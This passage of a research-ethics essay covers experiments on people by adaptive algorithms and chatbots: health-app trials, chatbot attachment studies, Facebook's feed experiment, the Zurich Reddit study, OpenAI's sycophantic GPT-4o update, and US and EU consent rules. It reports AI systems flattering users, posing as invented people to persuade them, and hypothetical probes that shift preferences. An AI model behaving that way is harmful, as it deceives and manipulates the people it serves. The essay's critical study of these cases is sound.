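*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff monitored the system while it ran. The paper classifies issues by severity. Red issues harm participants or ruin data and need immediate attention, yellow issues stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green issues only need documenting. Red issues included too many or too few prompts and a probability outside its limits. Staff checked for these by hand in Oralytics and never found one. Early in the trial, they noticed that very few people had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another part of the software had sent out blank schedules before receiving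 its decisions.

A similar trial, MiWaves, sent prompts to 122 young adults to help them use less cannabis. On the first day, the researchers removed some fraudulent sign-ups, but the algorithm didn't receive that information, and one participant got the prompt meant for another. Checks on the algorithm's probabilities can't detect that kind of mistake.

Oralytics also exceeded a limit that participants had been told about, because faulty synchronisation caused some messages to arrive outside the 70-day period. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) excluded ten people from its analysis for this reason.

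Every participant in the first trial had the app, so the trial cannot show how much the app improved brushing overall. *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a registry entry copied by Tundra Space, lists a trial of 230 people, scheduled from January 2026 to September 2027, in which only one group gets the coaching.

A much larger trial of exercise prompts did have a control group. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 consenting Fitbit users and analysed data from 7,711 of them. One group got no prompts, one got random prompts, one got prompts based on their survey answers about what kept them from exercising, and one got prompts chosen by a learning algorithm. After a month, the algorithm group walked 296 more steps a day than the group without prompts and 238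 more than the survey group. In the second month, its lead over the group without prompts was 210 steps a day, and its leads over the other two groups were no longer statistically significant.

The survey group did no better than the group that received random prompts, so asking people what held them back was a poor substitute for observing how they responded. However, the advantage of observing was small and may have been brief.

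### Trials that measure how chatbots change people

HeartSteps and Oralytics measure behaviour. Trials of chatbots have come closer to measuring changes in what people want.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 people. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires scored loneliness from 1 to 4, time with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use from 1 to 5.

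The differences were small. Compared with text, the engaging voice lowered dependence by 0.11 and loneliness by 0.03, and the neutral voice lowered dependence by 0.07 and loneliness by 0.04. Compared with freely chosen topics, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 and lowered dependence by 0.06. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they had chosen how long to use it, so the chatbot was not necessarily the cause.

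These numbers are hard to interpret as preference shifts for three reasons. No group went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the small overall fall in loneliness came from ChatGPT or the season. Dependence was first measured after a week of use, so any shift in that week became part of the baseline. Finally, the comparisons hold daily use constant, which can distort a randomised comparison when the treatment itself changes use. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day but used text for only 4.4.

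*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers built chatbots that seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest. They did this by adding a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1. A multiplier λ sets the dose, from −1 for a cold, formal chatbot to +1 for the most relationship-seeking one.

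The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them finished. Another 1,506 people had a single session, then answered a survey about a month later. The table compares results after repeated use for the two relationship-seeking doses and the two relationship-avoiding ones.

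| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is, averaged over the month | +7.4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The last row comes closest to a preference shift as defined here, because Kirk and colleagues asked about this intention before and after the four weeks. The baseline is how people's intentions changed with a cold chatbot. The researchers found no benefit to emotional or social health from the warmer chatbots.

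Liking and wanting moved in different directions. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the lead had fallen to 4 points. Over the same weeks, their sadness at the end of conversations grew. Among all participants, 23 per cent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and relationship-seeking produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it. A penalty calculated from ratings would have reflected the fading effect but not the growing attachment.

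The results also challenge two shortcuts for estimating sensitivity. The first is to test users once and check back later. A single session had no detectable effect on intentions a month later (a difference of 1.3 points), so a service that did this would have classed its users as stable. The second is to use a strong probe, which gave the most information per person in the linear model. Here the effect was largest at a moderate dose of about λ = 0.5, so a test at full strength would have underestimated the effect of a milder chatbot. The typical chatbot released in 2025 corresponded to about λ = 0.3.

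### How many people it takes to measure a small shift

Suppose a trial compares two equal groups. It should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. If individual answers have a standard deviation of σ, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent.

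One can work out σ for the intention to seek AI companionship from the uncertainty that Kirk and colleagues report. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 3.20 to 8.46, which implies a standard error of 2.63/1.96 = 1.34. About 730 people finished in each of the two groups, so

σ ≈ 1.34/√(2/730) ≈ 25.6 points.

This figure adjusts for differences in people's starting answers, but the rows for Fang and colleagues use the spread of answers at the first measurement without this adjustment.

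| Difference to detect | σ | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.83 points in intention to seek companionship, as in Kirk and colleagues | 25.6 | about 300 |
| A quarter of that, 1.46 points | 25.6 | about 4,800 |
| 0.11 in emotional dependence, as in Fang and colleagues | 0.73 | about 690 |
| 0.04 in loneliness, as in Fang and colleagues | 0.77 | about 5,800 |

If people's first and last answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for their first answers multiplies the required number of people by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, that number falls from 690 to about 250. Even with r = 0.9, detecting the loneliness difference would take about 1,100 people per group, and Fang and colleagues had about 330 for each mode of conversation. A trial with groups of 330 would usually miss a true difference that small, so their loneliness result needs repeating.

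Smaller shifts take more people to measure, so measuring them can do more harm in total. If the exposed group shifts by δ per person, its total shift is nδ = 15.7σ²/δ. That is about 1,800 points when δ is 5.83, and about 7,100 when δ is 1.46. Under a quadratic penalty, the total penalty is nδ² = 15.7σ², whatever the size of the shift. A designer who wants to confirm that a chatbot's influence is negligible therefore has to expose thousands of people to it.

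These numbers are for a group's average. A trial needs four times as many people in total to detect a difference of the same size between the sensitivities of two halves of the population, and it still doesn't measure any one person's sensitivity. HeartSteps can estimate individual responses because it randomises the same person hundreds of times and each outcome takes only half an hour to measure. Repeated testing doesn't work for a lasting preference shift, because nobody can return to their old preferences for a second test.

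### Agreeing to a change in what one wants

Participants in all these trials consented, but to different changes. People joined HeartSteps to become more active, so a lasting taste for walking would be a success by their own standards. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did not sign up in order to want AI companionship more. Researchers can warn of such a change in a consent form, but they cannot state its size, because the trial is meant to measure it. A detailed warning could also influence participants' answers.

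As with Bob and the conspiracy content, it is unclear whose approval should count. A volunteer may say beforehand that they would hate to become attached to a chatbot, then become attached and be glad of it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 93.2 per cent agreed that they had enjoyed the study. That is reassuring, but it can't show that they would have accepted the change in advance.

One cautious rule is to accept a change in a person's preferences only if the person approves of it both before and after. Researchers could ask volunteers at the start which changes they would regret, and leave out anyone who would regret the one under study. But the rule would also exclude some good changes, such as when a sceptical volunteer discovers something they are later grateful for.

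Besides asking for consent, researchers can give participants a way to leave a trial, but this protects them only from harm they notice and object to. Every conversation in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had a button that ended the session and alerted the team. Participants used it only for technical faults. Someone who has come to want the chatbot more has little reason to press it. The participants also earned bonuses for completing each week, which may have discouraged them from leaving.

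A stopping rule could instead use the weekly questionnaires. For example, the team could withdraw anyone whose sadness at the end of a week's conversations had risen by 20 points since the week before. If a person's answers vary by 15 points from week to week for no particular reason, each comparison would remove about one unaffected person in six. A rule based on a group's average would be more reliable, but many people would have shifted by the time it stopped the trial. Even a group rule might have stopped this trial too late, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

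Debriefing gives people the facts so they can judge their new wish for themselves. The participants received educational material every week and a longer explanation of the research when they finished. The weekly material did not prevent the rise in their intention to seek AI companionship. The last measurements came at the end of the four weeks, so they don't show whether the final explanation reduced that intention.

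Only a follow-up can show whether a shift lasts. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with the companion chatbot Replika or played word games for three weeks, and four weeks later the researchers checked how many in each group were still using the chatbot or playing the games. A trial with a follow-up needs more participants, because the shift may have shrunk and some people will not return. If a shift of 5.83 points has halved by the follow-up, each group needs about 1,200 people instead of 300. If 86.5 per cent return, as in the single-session study by Kirk and colleagues, each group has to start with about 1,400. A follow-up can detect lasting harm but does not treat it, so the trial also needs a plan for helping the people affected.

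Testing only treatments whose effects wear off would protect participants most. A HeartSteps participant can stop the suggestions, and the dosage measure is based on the assumption that fatigue fades within days. But ending the exposure may not restore the preference, and researchers can't know that a shift is reversible until someone has undergone it and recovered. They can test in stages, starting with a few people, a brief exposure and a long follow-up. With small early groups, researchers can detect large lasting effects, but the sample-size calculation shows that they will miss small ones. Persuading someone back to their old preference would be a second intervention, and by then the person may not want it.

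Consent also covers only the people in the trial. Kirk and colleagues measured which dose of relationship-seeking creates the most attachment and demand for companionship. A regulator could use that result to set a limit, but a company could use it to choose the most habit-forming setting for millions of users who never consented.

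## Experiments on unknowing users and the rules on consent

Unlike the people in those trials, most people in online experiments don't know that researchers are studying them. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. Three cases became public in unusual detail.

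### Facebook's edited news feeds

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether people's emotions respond to those of their friends online. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer of the negative ones. Each time someone in these groups opened the feed, the software hid each post of the targeted kind with a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, depending on the user's ID. Two control groups had a comparable share of posts hidden at random. The hidden posts remained visible on the friends' own pages.

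The researchers then counted emotional words in the participants' own posts. The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with the control groups.

| Change to the feed | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest change is one word in a thousand. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so it amounts to one positive word fewer for every five people. In standard deviations, the larger effects were about 0.02. By the sample-size formula used above for the chatbot trials, detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 39,000 people per group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 157,000. Facebook had about 155,000 in each group. (The paper gives 0.001 for the rise in negative words, but this looks like a slip, because the test statistic beside it implies about 0.01.)

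Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects still matter at Facebook's scale, where they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The same reasoning applies to their experiment, which by these figures removed about 30,000 positive words from what people wrote. A few people could also have reacted strongly without the average showing it. None of the participants could complain about the study or leave it, because they didn't know about it.

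The paper described users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Two of the three researchers were at Cornell University when the study ran. Cornell's review board decided that its rules on human research did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal PNAS, told Retraction Watch that the data presumably already existed when the researchers applied to the board. After a public outcry, PNAS editor-in-chief Verma wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Verma also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules, and stood by the decision to publish.

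Researchers could study emotional contagion without editing anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn, Kramer and colleagues (2014) used rainfall, which changes what people in a wet city post and so what their friends in dry cities read. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) compared what a random sample of Twitter users had read with what they then wrote. Such methods rest on more assumptions than a randomised experiment, and they work only when something outside the service happens to change what users read.

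### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to an argument that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post comments written by language models, without telling anyone on the forum. The dates come from *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

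Another model guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories, so that the replies could be tailored to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces this model's instructions, which included the false statement that the users had given informed consent. The replies were often written as if by invented people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

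Willison doubts that the study could compare AI with human debaters. Its instructions let the model make up a persona, and anyone free to invent a life story may argue more persuasively than someone who sticks to the truth. A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change, since it records what a person said once. The team would have struggled to ask people weeks later whether they still held the new view without revealing the experiment.

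The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that such advice is not legally binding. The team did not inform participants and broke the forum's rule against AI comments. The forum's moderators said that during the study the team also switched from arguments based on general values, which the committee had reviewed, to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university later said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left before the study began.

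The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators pointed to an alternative used by OpenAI, which had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving the people who wrote them.

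At first the university defended the project. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling of users was a concern.

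### What a test of approval misses

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI had tested the update on users before releasing it. Its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a promising model to a small number of people and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. These results looked good, as did the offline tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

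The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training, and OpenAI believes this weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The company then tested whether users approved of the model. Because the training had used much the same signal, the test largely checked whether the training had worked.

A larger test would not have helped. Suppose that in one conversation in a thousand, the new model encourages someone in a harmful plan, and the person is pleased and gives a thumbs-up. A test of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 such cases, and each would raise the model's score. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if each had one conversation a week, there would be 500,000 such cases every week after the release.

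The other gap is that short tests can miss how users change over time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Even a longer test would need to measure more than approval, because the four-week chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues found that people's attachment to a warm chatbot could grow while their enjoyment of it faded.

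OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look favourable, and to consider letting volunteers try models before launch. The volunteers would at least know they were testing something, but they may be less susceptible to flattery than people who turn to a chatbot when distressed.

### The case for testing without consent

The test itself caused little of this harm. If OpenAI had skipped it, everyone would still have received the new model, and no more of them would have consented.

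*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) defends A/B tests mainly by arguing that if a company may give everyone version A, or everyone version B, without asking, then giving each version to half of them takes away nobody's choice and exposes nobody to an unacceptable version. The test also shows which version is better. The education company Pearson, for example, drew criticism for randomly varying whether its software showed students encouraging messages. The students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have followed its instincts and shown everyone the messages, which was the worse version.

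Facebook's ranking algorithm already hid many posts every day, with unknown effects on people's emotions, so forbidding the experiment would have left that influence in place and unmeasured. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, 2019) goes further and argues that organisations with captive audiences, such as hospitals and schools, often have an ethical duty to test what they do. In an interview for Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer said that the alternative to testing is to rely on the intuitions of whoever happens to be in charge.

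Many people seem to judge tests more harshly than untested policies. In 16 studies, Meyer and colleagues described decisions to 5,873 participants and asked how appropriate they were. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 3.93 for printing the checklist on every doctor's badge, 4.35 for putting up posters and 2.74 for a randomised test comparing the two. Across four of the experiments, 18 per cent of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about an untested policy.

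Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 per cent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 per cent, but a test that hands them out at random is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if nobody minds experiments. A test should therefore be compared with each person's less favoured option. In their estimates for seven of the nine scenarios, the tests scored 3.48 and the less favoured options 3.44.

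In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test lower than the policy they liked less. About a quarter of participants objected to the test but to neither policy, though 37 per cent ranked the test as the best option.

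Later results are also mixed. A team led by Nina Mazar ran seven studies with varied wording and participants from several countries. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact repeat of an earlier study found an aversion to experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that this repeat confirmed the original finding and that the other six studies changed the scenarios in several ways. The exchange of letters continued into 2024.

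People's choices may differ from what they approve of. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how a real programme should persuade low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39 per cent judged a randomised test the most moral option, but 72 per cent of another group chose it when their choice could decide what happened to 200 households. Members of the second group could also earn money later by predicting the results, which gave some of them a personal reason to want the information. They were also choosing for other people, and broad public support for a test would not mean that the households in it had agreed.

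### Where the defence runs out

The defence depends on each version being acceptable on its own. The GPT-4o test roughly meets that condition, since neither OpenAI nor its users knew beforehand that the new version was worse. The Zurich study doesn't meet it, because few people would accept a policy of answering everyone on the forum with comments from invented rape victims, and randomising who receives such comments can't make them acceptable. Dietvorst and colleagues make the same point about OkCupid, a dating site that misled some customers about how well they matched a potential date.

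Meyer and colleagues' argument covers a company choosing between two versions it would be willing to release. A probe often fails that condition by the agent's own estimates. The agent in the two-type model is willing to release only one of its two options, because it would reject showing the item to everyone without a test. It shows the item the first time only to learn from the result.

The results of a test can also help a company influence users more, as with the trial that measured which chatbot creates the most attachment. This is no reason to avoid testing in medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same outcome. The objection is stronger when the company earns more from the people it has changed.

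The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), criticised the Facebook and OkCupid experiments on procedural grounds. University researchers doing similar work would normally need participants' consent and a review board's approval, and these experiments had neither. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* cites Grimmelmann for the two main complaints about the Facebook experiment, that users had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Meyer and colleagues can reply that Facebook also changes its feed without consent or review. It is inconsistent to object only to the experiments, but reviewing major changes to the feed as well could remove the inconsistency.

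### American rules

US federal agencies share a set of regulations on human research called the Common Rule. It generally requires informed consent and approval by an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks. A board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impractical without the waiver, so even full review might not have given Facebook's users a choice.

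The Common Rule applies to research that those agencies conduct or fund, and to other research at institutions that choose to follow it. It usually doesn't cover a private company's tests of its own product. Maryland law extends the federal standard to all human-subjects research in the state, and Grimmelmann has argued that it covered the Facebook and OkCupid experiments.

A chatbot tutor might run a probe that no human designed, such as suggesting a hands-on activity in the middle of a lesson, partly to test whether the student will come to like such activities. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a human subject as someone whom an investigator studies. The tutor's probe gathers information about one student for use in the next few lessons, and no investigator is involved, so the rule would almost certainly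 not apply, even at a federally funded university. If a researcher analysed the conversations afterwards, the conversations would be existing data, as Fiske presumed Facebook's data were.

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act would regulate companies directly. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in 2019, and later versions followed in 2021 and 2023, but none became law. The bill would forbid online services with more than 100 million users from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. Accepting general terms of service would not count as consent. Each company would also need an independent review board with the power to approve, change or reject such research, and at least every 90 days the company would have to disclose any experiments meant to increase engagement.

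These provisions would have required Facebook to get consent from the 689,003 users in its experiment, and they would probably cover A/B tests like OpenAI's. They would not have covered the Zurich team, because it did not run Reddit. They mostly would not cover the tutor's probe either, because nobody has divided students into groups. The bill defines behavioural research broadly enough that one could argue the probe should go to the review board, but the board would need a plan to review in advance, and the tutor forms its plan during the lesson.

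### The European Union's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether or not anyone calls the practice an experiment, and has applied since 2 February 2025.

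This is the rule most likely to apply to a model's own probe. It covers techniques whose purpose or effect is to distort behaviour, and the Act's preamble states that the company need not have intended significant harm. A chatbot that deceived a depressed user to see how they reacted could fall under it. The tutor's suggestion would not, because it is neither deceptive nor likely to do significant harm. A million probes that each shifted someone's tastes a little probably wouldn't either. The Act does count harm to groups, but it would be hard to show that the small changes added up to significant harm.

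Articles 60 and 61 deal with testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 lets a company try out certain high-risk AI systems on people before putting them on the market, if it meets conditions that include these:

- The market surveillance authority has approved a testing plan.
- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Qualified people oversee it, and someone can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
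- Participants have given informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

To obtain consent under Article 61, the company must explain the test's purpose, its expected length, any inconvenience, and participants' rights to refuse, to leave and to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. Article 60 makes an exception for some law enforcement tests where asking for consent would prevent the testing.

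The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter, and the postponement does not appear to change their start date of 2 August 2026.

Article 61's consent rules are the most detailed of those considered here, but their scope is narrow. They concern high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education. A school's AI tutor that assesses students and adapts their lessons could qualify, whereas a video recommender or a general chatbot normally would not. The rules also cover only temporary tests before release. Once the tutor is on the market, its probes are part of its ordinary operation, and Article 61 doesn't require anyone to ask students for consent.

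### A probe without an experimenter

Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Fernando Diaz and Hanna Wallach raised this problem in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016). The paper is about what they call autonomous experimentation, in which a system automatically chooses which options to try on which users, as the bandit algorithms above do. They argued that such systems pose risks of their own, which the controversy over Facebook had not brought out, and that some common safeguards may not work on them.

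A consent form for an ordinary trial can describe both treatments, but a system that invents each test from a student's last answer has nothing specific to describe in advance. Explaining each test as it went along would often change the student's response. A model can also do little to check for itself whether people have consented. In the Zurich study, the model's instructions falsely stated that they had, and it had no way to find out otherwise.

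A rule requiring consent for anything a chatbot does to learn about its user would be simple, but it would cover even the question "How do you prefer to learn?" A narrower rule could cover only probes that risk changing the person. Someone would then have to identify those probes, and a transcript doesn't show whether a chatbot tutor suggested an activity as a test, as good teaching or as both.

Regulators could instead look at the decisions that developers themselves make: whether to reward a model for information, how far ahead the model plans, and how strongly it may act on one person. A review board could examine those choices before release, much as the HeartSteps team set limits on its algorithm's probabilities before the trial. Users could then consent to a stated range of probes, with a cap on each person's exposure, rather than to each probe separately.

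That would mean treating a model's release as the start of a trial. The existing rules fit this poorly because they were written for trials that end. Article 60 limits a test to a year, but a tutor that learns by probing students would keep testing them for as long as they used it.
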